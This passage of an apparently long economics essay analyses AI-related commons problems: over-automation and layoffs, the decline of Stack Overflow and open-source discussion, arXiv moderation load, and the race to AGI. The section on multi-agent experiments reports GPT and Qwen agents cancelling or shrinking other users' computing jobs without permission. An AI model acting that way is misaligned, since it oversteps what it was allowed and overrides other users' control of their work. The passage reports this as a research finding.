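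A firm that foresees the trap still cannot avoid it alone. Suppose one of the seven holds back to 35% while the others stay at 65%. Its rivals' layoffs cost it 0.195 per task whatever it does. Holding back costs it another 0.045, which turns its gain of 0.016 into a loss of about 0.029. Its restraint is worth 0.015 to each of the six rivals, or 0.09 in total, but it cannot collect any of that. As Tsoukalas put it in HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*, "no single firm feels the full hit of its own layoffs". Forecasting its rivals' choices does not help either, because those choices affect the firm's profit but not which choice is best for it.

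A monopolist has no rivals to share the loss with. With $N = 1$ the two formulas are the same, and the firm automates 35%. Two firms would automate 52.5% each, and a hundred would automate nearly 70%, which leaves them with almost none of the gain. This makes fragmented industries the place to look for the problem. (The result concerns automation only. A monopolist may harm its customers in other ways, such as by charging more.)

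If AI only becomes cheaper, $s$ rises by the same amount in both formulas, so the gap stays the same until firms run out of tasks to automate. The gap widens if AI produces more per task than a person, because each firm then also automates to take sales from its rivals. Since all firms do this, their shares don't change, but they all automate more. Suppose AI produces 10% more per task, each firm's full wage bill is 1, and the sector has 10 of demand that does not come from its workers' wages. The paper's formula then implies that firms automate about 78% of their tasks instead of 65%, while the joint optimum stays at 35%. Firms earn about 0.03 less profit per task than if none of them had automated anything.

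Easier integration can widen or close the gap between how much the firms automate and their joint optimum. As $k$ falls from 1 to 0.65, the firms in the example reach full automation while the joint optimum rises only to 54%, so the gap grows. If $k$ falls to 0.35, full automation is also the joint optimum and the gap disappears, because AI saves more per task (0.70) than the sector loses in sales (0.35). If the saving were smaller than the lost sales, the joint optimum would be no automation, however easy integration became.

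### Owners spend money too

The most common objection is that a firm's savings on wages become someone's income, which that person can spend. Finviz quotes Gerard MacDonell, the founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, making this argument against an essay by Citrini Research that imagined a spiral of AI layoffs and falling demand. He was not responding to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, but their model relies on a similar loop. MacDonell appeals to Say's law, the principle that "production generates income and that this income must accrue to someone". Advisorpedia's *When Supply Outruns Demand* illustrates the law with Joe, who makes shoes for Sally and can therefore ask her for something of equal value, in this case a pizza.

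Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend their model to let owners spend part of their profits in the sector. Each firm then behaves as though it had fewer rivals, because it bears more of the harm it does to total profit, through lost sales. In the worked example, if owners spend half their profits in the sector, the seven firms act like four and automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%. The joint optimum doesn't change, so most of the gap between it and the firms' level of automation remains.

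That reply leaves out investment, which is what owners mostly do with money they don't consume. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, include it in a model of a whole economy. Their workers spend everything they earn, while their capitalists save more of each extra unit of income the richer they get. Firms automate a share $J$ of production, and that share of output goes to the owners of capital. Workers therefore buy $(1-J)Y$ of total output $Y$, and the rest must go to capitalists' consumption and to investment. Calling those two together $X$ gives

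$$Y = (1-J)Y + X, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Y = \frac{X}{J}.$$

If automation raises $J$ from 0.40 to 0.44, $X$ has to rise by 10% to keep output the same. If $X$ doesn't change, output falls by 9%. The extra income goes to someone, as Say's law holds, but the recipients won't necessarily spend 10% more. In the version of the model where policy doesn't respond, they don't, and firms also cut investment because they expect weak sales. As a result, output and employment fall even though productivity rises.

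When the central bank instead keeps the economy at full employment, the same advance in AI leads to a boom. Investment rises first and workers' consumption rises later, since workers get a smaller share of a much larger output. Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles. Early on, real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed, and prices have to rise because money wages are slow to fall. Later, interest rates may have to go below zero because workers' spending is weak. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, but they think it may be hard to prevent one with monetary policy alone.

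Whether the layoff trap involves a demand commons at all depends partly on how well the central bank stabilizes demand. If policy replaced every sale that the sector lost through automation, the firms' joint optimum in the worked example would rise to 70% automation, which is also what each firm would choose on its own. The gap would close without any firm automating less. A fixed injection of spending would not close it, because sales would still fall with each further task that firms automated.

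It also matters where the owners who profit from automation live. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), profits that go to foreign owners leave the domestic economy, while a low-skilled household with enough wealth is partly protected by its own capital income. Because profits can be spent elsewhere, Say's law is more likely to hold for the world as a whole than for a town that has just lost a call centre.

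### Lower prices for somebody

A less familiar objection, which seems more damaging, is that automation doesn't change how much the sector makes or sells in the basic model. AI does a task exactly as well as a person, so output stays the same, and when customers have less to spend, the price falls until everything sells.

In the earlier example, each of the seven firms has a wage bill of 1, and demand from other sources is 10. Total spending is 13.5 with no automation and about 11.9 at 65% automation. The quantity of goods is the same, so the price falls by 12%, and buyers whose incomes do not depend on these firms can buy 13% more with the same money. Much of the firms' lost revenue is therefore a gain to these buyers. That part of the loss is a pecuniary externality, like the one among herders who sell in the same market. An agreement among the firms to automate only 35% would raise profits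 and workers' incomes, but it would also raise prices for everyone else.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede part of this. They note that where AI produces more per task, their welfare measure understates the gain in what people can consume, because it counts money. But the point also applies to their basic case, where output stays constant. Showing that over-automation is wasteful for society, and not only bad for the sector, requires a real loss in addition to the lower revenue. That loss could come from wages and prices that adjust too slowly, so that goods go unmade, as in Fornaro and Wolf's slump, or from displaced workers whose time goes to waste.

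### One sector, one period

The model has a single sector, which the paper describes as a conservative choice because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. They do, but the worked example is hard to match to a real industry, because it assumes that workers spend half their pay on their own industry's products, and very few people do. If software workers spend 1% of their pay on software, $\ell$ is 0.007 instead of 0.35, and seven software firms would over-automate by only 0.6 percentage points relative to their own joint optimum. Nearly all the damage would fall on grocers, landlords and restaurants.

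Workers can spend half their income in "the sector" only if it includes a large part of the economy, and then it has thousands of firms. The gap is then slightly larger (35 points instead of 30), but the problem is now a shortage of demand across the whole economy, which central banks exist to manage. The result about monopolists also weakens, because a monopolist in one industry bears the loss of sales in its own industry but not in others, so it would over-automate too.

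The model also covers only one period. Firms can't easily reverse an automation project, so mistakes last longer, but displaced workers retrain and find new jobs, which shrinks the problem over time. In the revised abstract that Ganz quotes, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their setting as a "transitioning economy".

### What displaced workers earn next

Nothing in the model matters more than the income replacement rate. With everything else as in the worked example, the results are:

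| Share of lost pay recovered | Firms acting alone automate | Joint optimum for firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 20% |
| 30% | 65% | 35% |
| 70% | 68% | 55% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 120% | 71% | 80% |

In the last row, displaced workers move into better-paid work and spend more than before. Each firm gets only a seventh of the extra sales that its automation creates, so firms automate too little. The same reasoning that supports a tax on automation would then support a subsidy.

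Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the first three rows are more realistic, because workers who lost their jobs in past episodes suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. That is good evidence about those workers but weaker evidence about $\eta$, because demand depends on the total that all workers earn. Automation can also raise pay or create jobs for people who were never displaced, such as the electricians who wire data centres. Studies that follow only displaced workers will miss those gains, as well as losses among people who kept their jobs at lower pay.

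A related objection is that displaced workers looking for jobs push wages down, which gives firms less reason to automate. If the wage in the example drops from 1 to 0.8, firms automate 46% of tasks when 22% would be best for them jointly, so the gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 24. Wages could in principle fall until AI saved firms nothing, but workers would then earn little more than the machines cost.

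Some economists doubt that AI will displace enough workers for this problem to matter. Josh Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, sees little evidence in the data, or even in fairly bullish forecasts of AI's effects, that AI will need its own policy response. Jack Dorsey, who cut nearly half the staff of the payments company Block in February 2026, predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Sahm (2026), in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible*, replies that Block is not typical of the tens of millions of US businesses and that Dorsey had other options. Her point casts some doubt on a model that assumes all firms are identical.

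These doubts concern the size of the effect and do not dispute the mechanism. NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap* reports that Tsoukalas himself has warned against reading the paper as a prediction that AI will crash the economy. According to the paper's own discussion, the externality may be too small to detect if new jobs keep pace with automation.

### Firms that would keep their staff if others did

In the layoff trap, automating is the best choice whatever other firms do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) shows that this depends on what people add to the product. In its model, a firm in a local market for services such as law or design can use AI alongside a team, which it must pay however much work comes in. Or it can replace some or all of the team with AI and pay only for the work that comes in. Staff who check, customise and take responsibility for the work make each extra customer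 worth more. Keeping a team is therefore worthwhile if the market is big enough, and the market is bigger when other firms keep their teams too.

A made-up example shows how this can leave two stable outcomes. Suppose each firm's payroll is 100, automation would save all of it, and workers spend half their pay locally. Demand from elsewhere is 400 per firm, and before wages, a firm with staff earns 24 more per 100 of demand than an automated one. If every firm keeps its staff, demand is 450 per firm. Staff then bring in an extra 108 and cost 100, so no firm gains by automating. If every firm has automated, demand falls to 400 and staff would bring in only 96, so no firm gains by rehiring. The tipping point is where a third of firms have staff. Every firm earns more when all keep their staff than when all automate, but once all have automated, no firm can restore the better outcome alone.

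This is a stag hunt, so firms' expectations can change the outcome. Firms in the model reorganise at different times, and each has to guess what later ones will do. Starting from the same workforce, firms that expect a wave of layoffs may automate and so cause it, while firms that expect a recovery may rebuild their teams and turn out to be right. A believable promise by most firms to keep their staff could therefore be enough to prevent the layoffs, whereas talk alone cannot end the layoff trap.

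Wages can also fall in this model, which makes rehiring cheaper. Both outcomes still occur as long as the drop in workers' spending from lower wages affects firms more than the saving on payroll.

How well AI works without supervision may determine which of the two models fits. Banerjee and Wang give a numerical example based partly on the ratio of revenue to payroll in US professional services. When AI needs a good deal of supervision, keeping staff is the only equilibrium. When AI is highly autonomous, there are two equilibria, and when it is more autonomous still, automating becomes the dominant strategy. If this is roughly right, firms could solve the problem by reassuring each other only for a limited period. That period may never come for routine work in which customers place little value on human involvement.

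### Workers who cannot borrow

Firms can automate too fast even if total demand never falls. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) starts from the facts that displaced workers take a long time to move into new work and can't borrow much in the meantime.

Suppose a round of automation lowers workers' incomes by 100 this year and raises them by 120 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, next year's 120 is worth 114 today, so the change is worthwhile for a worker who can borrow at that rate. But a worker who can't borrow has to live on less now. If that worker spends half as much this year as next, a unit of income today may be worth about twice as much as a unit next year, so the 120 is worth only about 60. Firms decide at the market interest rate and ignore this difference.

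Beraja and Zorzi find that firms automate too quickly because they don't take into account that displaced workers lose income early in the transition, when they run out of ways to borrow. A government would slow automation even if it had no wish to redistribute income. In the numerical version of their model, the best policy raises welfare by 4%, and slowing automation brings important gains even when social insurance is generous. The reason to slow automation weakens as displaced workers find new jobs or retire.

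This argument avoids the main weaknesses of the layoff trap. It doesn't depend on how many firms there are or where workers spend their money, and a central bank that kept total spending steady would not remove the problem. But it assumes that governments can't lend to displaced workers or compensate them in full. If they could, firms could automate faster without harming anyone in this way.

### Machines that barely pay for themselves

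The economists Daron Acemoglu, of MIT, and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, have given a different argument that companies automate too much. Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) reports their conclusion that automation since the 1980s has worsened inequality, held back wages and hurt productivity. The harm to productivity is surprising, since firms automate to cut costs. Their explanation involves technology they call "so-so", which is just good enough to replace a worker but hardly better or cheaper. A self-checkout till is a common example.

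Suppose a worker costs 100 and a machine that does the same job costs 95. The firm buys the machine and saves 5. Society has spent 95 to free a worker, so it gains only if that worker's next job produces more than 95. If the next job produces 60, society loses 35. If the machine cost only 30, society would gain 30 from the same layoff. The firm compares the cost of the machine with the wage, but society's gain depends on what the worker could produce elsewhere. When wages exceed what workers could produce elsewhere, as they often do for people who have a strong union or skills specific to one employer, firms replace too many workers.

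The same comparison can be applied to the layoff trap by counting goods instead of money. In the worked example, AI costs 0.30 per task and a displaced worker recovers 30% of a wage of 1. Suppose that the 30% is all pay for new work, and that the work is worth what it pays. Each automated task then uses 0.30 in AI to free labour worth 0.30 elsewhere, and the integration cost makes this a net loss. The best amount of automation is therefore none, and the firms' 65% is even further from the optimum than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculated. If the 30% comes from transfers instead, the loss is larger because the worker produces nothing new.

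The claim of over-automation can hold despite the objection about lower prices, but the waste then comes from workers' lost time, and the lost sales are mostly a transfer. Some of the calculation's assumptions count against AI. It assumes that free time has no value, that the whole price of AI is a real cost, although part of it may be the supplier's profit, and that AI does the job no better than a person. The result is also sensitive to the replacement rate. If displaced workers recover 80% of their pay in new jobs, the best rate of automation rises to 50%, compared with the 69% that firms would choose. If they recover all of it, both figures are 70%.

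## The view that AI users wear down shared knowledge

Programmers used to post puzzling error messages on public websites and wait for a stranger to answer. Now they can ask an AI model and get an answer in seconds, but nobody else can look that answer up later. Much of the models' programming ability comes from training on public answers. Ordinary users are the herders in this version of the commons. Each saves time by asking a model, but if enough of them switch, fewer new public answers appear for anyone, including the companies that train the next models.

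Suppose that posting a question takes the programmer 30 minutes and asking a model takes 2, while a public answer would have saved 10 minutes for each of 50 later readers. Asking the model saves the programmer 28 minutes but loses the readers 500, so the group is 472 minutes worse off. It is still the sensible choice for the programmer, who gets none of those 500 minutes. The later readers lose nothing, though, if a model gives them the right answer as quickly as a search would. The harm is therefore limited to questions that models can't answer well until somebody has answered them in public, such as questions about software that came out last month.

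### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) covers the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Posts on Stack Overflow were already declining, so the study compares it with four similar sites whose users had less reason to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming sites, one Russian and one Chinese, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in those countries. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at.

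Weekly posts on Stack Overflow dropped from about 60,000 to 40,000. Relative to the comparison sites, posting fell by an average of 15% over the period and by 25% by the end. The true effect may be larger, because some users of those sites probably switched to AI too. Stack Overflow was losing more than its weakest posts, since votes on posts barely changed and experts cut back as well as novices.

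The decline since then makes those figures look small. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public data:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Stack Overflow had lost nearly half its monthly questions before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain the first part of its decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) traces the decline to 2014, when moderators began closing questions faster. But unfriendly moderation is a poor explanation for a 99% fall in under four years. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Burtch et al.'s *Beyond Code* (2025)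 found that ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site, so people did not simply tire of online forums.

The kind of question that disappeared matters as much as the number. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The basic questions that disappeared were mostly on subjects that already had plenty of answers. This part of the evidence is reassuring, because models can already answer such questions.

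However, these are shares of a collapsing total. If the same shares held across the whole site, basic questions fell from roughly 36,500 a month to 280, and advanced questions fell from roughly 16,000 to 2,200. The site would therefore also have lost about 86% of the questions that models were least able to answer.

### Open-source software and Wikipedia

Programmers also share knowledge through open-source software, which anyone may read, reuse and improve. *Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) followed about 38,000 freelance developers from 2019 to 2025 on GitHub, a site where people store and discuss code. Before AI tools spread, a developer who produced more code in a given quarter usually also joined more in public discussion by reviewing other people's work or commenting on their projects. After mid-2022 that link weakened by about 44%. Among 237 developers who answered a survey, the change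 coincided with when they said they had adopted AI, and it was larger for heavier users.

A weaker link doesn't necessarily mean less discussion, because it would also appear if a developer doubled their output with AI and reviewed as much as before. Jiang's evidence better supports the claim that public exchange has not kept up with output than the claim that it has declined.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models how AI use could reduce the supply of open-source software. Many maintainers of open-source packages earn little from them directly but benefit when users visit, because visibility leads to paid work or recognition. In vibe coding, an AI agent chooses and assembles the packages, and the user may not know which ones it picked. Suppose AI doubles a package's users from 1,000 to 2,000 but cuts the share who ever visit its page from 10% to 2%. Visits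 fall from 100 to 40, so the maintainer is worse off with twice the users. In the model, people then share fewer and lower-quality packages, and users can end up worse off despite having better AI. The effect depends on how maintainers earn their living, since one whose employer pays for the work has much less to lose from fewer visits.

The evidence for Wikipedia is thinner. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Lyu and co-authors, including Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, in which people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an encyclopedia.

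### A model of knowledge collapse

A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about that patient and a little about disease in general. Acemoglu and colleagues build their model on this kind of learning. In the model, everyone makes a decision that depends on shared general knowledge and on knowledge of their own case. Knowledge of their own case is useless without the general knowledge to interpret it.

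Let $X$ be the precision of general knowledge and $Y$ the precision of what a person knows about their own case. The chance of getting the general part right is $G(X)$ and the chance of getting the specific part right is $G(Y)$, where $G(\tau) = 2\Phi(\sqrt{\tau}) - 1$ and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A person who puts in effort $e$ has

$$Y = \sigma^{-2} + \lambda_I e + \tau_A,$$

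which adds together what they knew anyway, what they learn by effort and what AI tells them. In the simplest version of the model, they choose $e$ to maximise $G(X)G(Y) - e^{\alpha}/\alpha$, where the last term is the cost of effort.

Their effort also adds to general knowledge, but by too little for them to take into account. General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t} + \Sigma^2.$$

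Here $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, and $\Sigma^2$ measures how fast the world changes, making old knowledge outdated. The constants $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_G$ measure how much people learn from each unit of effort.

More accurate AI gives people less reason to study their own case, so they put in less effort and general knowledge declines. Knowledge of a case is worth less to people who lack the general knowledge to interpret it, so effort falls again. Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon = 1/(\alpha - 1)$, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower level. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4, general knowledge can fall to zero, and it always does once AI is accurate enough.

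The table shows the model's long-run outcome for one illustrative case, with $\varepsilon = 5$, $\sigma^{-2} = \lambda_I = 1$, $\Sigma^2 = 0.25$, and enough people to keep $X$ at 3 without AI. The society starts at $X = 3$.

| Accuracy of AI ($\tau_A$) | General part right | Own case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 68% | 62.6% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 71% | 63.0% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 73% | 62.2% |
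| 0.3 | 80% | 75% | 59.3% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 76% | 51.5% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 77% | 0% |

Some AI accuracy helps, but too much does harm, and at an accuracy of about 0.44 general knowledge disappears. Yet at every level of accuracy, each person is right to use the AI, given what everyone else knows. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best accuracy for society is finite. They also consider a regulator who deliberately makes the AI's advice less precise to preserve people's incentive to learn.

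An elasticity above 4 would mean that people's effort is very sensitive to the reward from learning. At exactly 4, a person whose reward halved would cut their effort by 94%. With an elasticity of 2 and the same initial stock of general knowledge, AI with an accuracy of 0.45 would leave people with an 88% chance of getting the general part right, and their chance of getting both parts right would rise from 64% to 68%. So the same AI either destroys general knowledge or improves decisions, depending on the elasticity. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* points out that nobody has measured it. It is probably lower in professions such as medicine, where people have to train for years regardless of what AI can do.

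Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects instead that the model has no older generation to pass on what it knows, because its cohorts are identical and never overlap. Robbins argues that adding an older generation would change the results about stability.

The basic model also assumes that AI discovers no general knowledge itself, which is no longer true. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) attributes OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to a large number of AI agents working together. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include AI discoveries, general knowledge never reaches zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it.

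In the illustration, even a few discoveries by AI make a difference. Suppose AI has an accuracy of 0.45, which earlier led to total collapse, but also adds 1% as much general knowledge each period as people did before AI. The chance of getting both parts right is then 54% instead of zero. If AI adds a ninth as much as people did, the chance is 64%, slightly better than with no AI at all. Total collapse therefore looks unlikely in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check an AI's work. The result is less reassuring for subjects where checking a claim requires observing the world.

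AI can also help people pool what they already know. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that, in their model, systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, but replacing them all with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

### Knowledge that moved

Reading an answer doesn't use it up, and the old answers on Stack Overflow are still there. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a senior Stack Overflow executive who thinks that the way people get knowledge has changed, and that headlines about the company's death wrongly treat this as a loss of knowledge. But old answers go out of date as software changes, so the archive loses value without new ones. A more serious version of the objection is that people still write new answers, but somewhere else. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer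 interviewed in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), now finds such discussions on the GitHub pages of individual projects. Those pages are public, so to that extent the commons has only moved.

Much of the rest has gone into private chats with AI models. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, the data from those chats belongs to the companies that own the models. A company with many users can learn from their questions while the public material that its rivals would need stops growing. This is more like the enclosure of English common land than overgrazing, because the knowledge survives but fewer people can get at it.

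Websites have also been restricting crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes a rapid decline in the "AI data commons", the stock of web pages that AI developers may freely use for training. A site that blocks crawlers protects its own work. But if most sites do this, academic researchers and new AI companies lose access too, while a company that copied the pages years ago still has them.

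A site could instead charge for access and spend the money on upkeep. Stack Overflow sells data licences, and Han and colleagues mention its 2024 partnership with OpenAI. Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* quotes the site's owner as reporting 12% revenue growth for Stack Overflow and a sister company, mostly thanks to Stack Overflow. So a knowledge site can make money from AI while its users leave. But the revenue goes to the owner, not to the volunteers who wrote the answers. The number of new questions kept falling after the OpenAI deal, which suggests that licensing earns money from the existing archive but gives people little reason to add to it.

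### Better stories that are more alike

A commons can also lose variety. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that AI made individual writers' stories more creative but also more similar to each other. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite a similar finding by Kosmyna and co-authors (2025) about essays people wrote with ChatGPT.

Variety matters most when readers need only a few outstanding works. If ten writers each have an independent 20% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Suppose AI raises each writer's chance to 25% but gives all ten the same idea, so that they succeed or fail together. Each writer is better off, but the chance that readers get anything outstanding falls to 25%. Real stories overlap far less, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

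### Moderators' time

An hour spent checking one paper can't be spent on another, so reviewers' attention is more like a pasture than knowledge is. Researchers post papers on the website arXiv, often before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

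With AI, writing an extra paper takes little effort. The author gets any credit for it, while moderators have to screen it and everyone else waits longer. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. According to The Insider (2026), rejected papers count towards the limit, but a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. Co-authors can therefore take turns uploading.

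Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports. That is 4.4% more than in September, whereas doubling every two years would imply growth of just under 3% a month. One month is little to go on, but the rule has the same weakness as a limit on each herder's animals, which doesn't limit the number of herders.

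Total submissions may be the wrong test, however. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If the cap stops them, moderators could have less to do even as submissions grow. The number of support tickets would be a better measure.

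Open-source maintainers have a similar problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites an analysis by CodeRabbit of 470 proposed changes to open-source projects. Changes written partly by AI had 10.8 problems each on average, compared with 6.5 for the rest. CodeRabbit sells code-review tools, so it has an interest in that result, but if the finding is even roughly right, AI-assisted contributions take maintainers more time to check.

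### One agent for each user

People increasingly use AI agents to act for them, and those agents deal with other people's agents over shared calendars and budgets. Paliskara and colleagues tested such interactions in 77 scenarios across four settings. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users, with teams in which each user had their own agent. The teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting.

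In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message each other and 7% for separate agents that couldn't. In another setting, assistants arranged a group meal or trip in which one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

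These results look like a tragedy of the commons, but many of the agents did nothing rather than taking too much. As the computing teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) also reports too little use of a shared resource. OpenAI's GPT agents and Alibaba's Qwen agents did often cancel or shrink other users' jobs without permission, but runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The budget couldn't cover every job, and nobody else was deciding which ones to drop.

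In a third setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. In 80% of the teams' failures, at least one agent had all the necessary facts by the end, but the patient still didn't get an appointment in time. A few standing instructions, such as to book before ending the call, raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

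In a prisoner's dilemma, advice about what was good for the group would have helped only if the agents were willing to put the group first. The advice did help, which suggests that the main problem was poor coordination. But the researchers wrote the instructions for every agent. Outside an experiment, each user instructs their own agent, and a user who wants the last appointment has little reason to tell the agent to give it up.

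## The view that competition serves society well enough

A critic can accept that developers gain by hurrying and that rivals push each other on, but still think AI is advancing at about the right pace, or even too slowly. Matthew Barnett argued for this view in May 2025, in comments under *What if we just didn't build AGI*, which describes the race to AGI as a coordination problem. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls himself an effective altruist (someone who tries to do the most good on the basis of evidence) who disagrees with most of that community about slowing AI down.

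### Shared stakes and a private prize

A factory that pollutes a river harms people downstream rather than itself, but Barnett points out that an AI that kills everyone would also kill its developer's staff and investors. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach nearly everybody, not only the winning developer's owners. A developer that shares these outcomes with everyone else should want AI to advance at about the same pace as everyone else does. On this view, developers race because they disagree about facts, with some expecting more growth or less danger than others.

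Suppose that developing AI faster is worth 10 to each person alive but adds a danger equivalent to a loss of 20 for each. The head of an AI company faces the same net loss as everyone else, and so would refuse to go faster even without considering the billions of others at risk. If there is also a private prize of 15 for arriving first, the head of the company gains 5 by going faster, while everyone else still loses 10. Barnett's argument therefore holds only if the prize is small compared with what developers stand to gain or lose along with everybody else.

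Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 model of racing teams, replied that the prize for leading is large. A company whose models are months behind may lose money on each sale while its competitors earn margins of 50%, and some leaders fear what a rival would do with power over AGI. He also argued that each developer counts only the risk it adds to the risk its rivals already create. The least worried developer sets a baseline level of risk, another takes slightly more to get ahead, and that becomes the new baseline.

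Barnett conceded that a small lead can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy, and that competition speeds AI up. But he doubted that these effects make the socially best pace meaningfully slower than the actual one, partly because other forces push the opposite way. Export controls, tariffs and future regulation can all slow AI, and they create a commons problem in the opposite direction, because the politicians who impose them get the credit while the whole world shares the harm.

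But opposite errors cancel only if they affect the same choice. A tariff on chips makes AI more expensive, but it gives a developer no reason to test a model for longer. The overall pace could be about right while the share of effort that goes to safety is much too low.

Barnett also argued that developers who truly wanted collective restraint would lobby for measures that slowed everyone, and he knew of no such lobbying. The pleas for a slowdown that Axios collected from OpenAI staff and others in 2026 partly meet that test, though a company gives up less by making a public plea than by supporting a specific law.

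The two disagree less than their language suggests. Shulman doesn't want a permanent ban and thinks that most AI companies wouldn't either. He thinks that without competition, most leaders who expect to build AGI would spend a year or two on safety testing as they approached it. So the practical question is whether that delay would do more good than harm.

### Why markets usually do too little research

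Most economists who study innovation worry about too little of it. An inventor bears the cost of a new idea, but imitators copy it and competition passes most of the gain to customers. Nordhaus (2005) concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* that innovators in the United States keep only a minuscule fraction of the social returns from technological advances. A 2004 version of the paper put their share at about 2.2%. At that share, an innovator breaks even only if the innovation's value to society is about 45 times what it cost to develop.

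When rivals race for a single prize, however, they can introduce an innovation too early, as Yoram Barzel showed in 1968. Suppose an innovation costs 100 to introduce, interest is 10% a year, and its yearly benefit grows by 5% a year. Waiting a year saves 10 in interest but loses that year's benefit, so the best time to introduce it is when the benefit reaches 10 a year. But if whoever comes first keeps all the benefits, someone will introduce it as soon as its future benefits are together worth 100 at that time. That happens when the benefit is only 5 a year, about 14 years earlier, and the race has then used up everything the innovation was worth beyond its cost.

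The two effects fit into one formula. Let the cost be $K$, the interest rate $r$, the growth rate of the benefit $g$, and the winner's share of the benefit $\sigma$. The best time is when the yearly benefit reaches $rK$, and the race brings the innovation when it reaches $(r-g)K/\sigma$. It therefore comes too early only if

$$\sigma > 1 - \frac{g}{r}.$$

In the example, the winner moves too early if it keeps more than half of the benefit and too late if it keeps less. A winner that kept only 2.2% would move more than 60 years too late. If the benefit grew by 9% a year instead of 5%, keeping just over 10% would be enough to make the winner move too early, so premature races are more likely for technologies whose benefits grow quickly.

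In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm that joins a research race lowers the others' chances of winning and ignores that loss. Suppose a discovery is worth 100, each laboratory costs 10 to run, and each has a 30% chance of success. Four laboratories would be best for society, because one of them will probably succeed and a fifth would add only about 7 to the expected value. Yet laboratories keep joining until there are nine. If the discovery were worth 1,000 to society and the winner still received only 100, the best number would be ten, and nine would be slightly too few.

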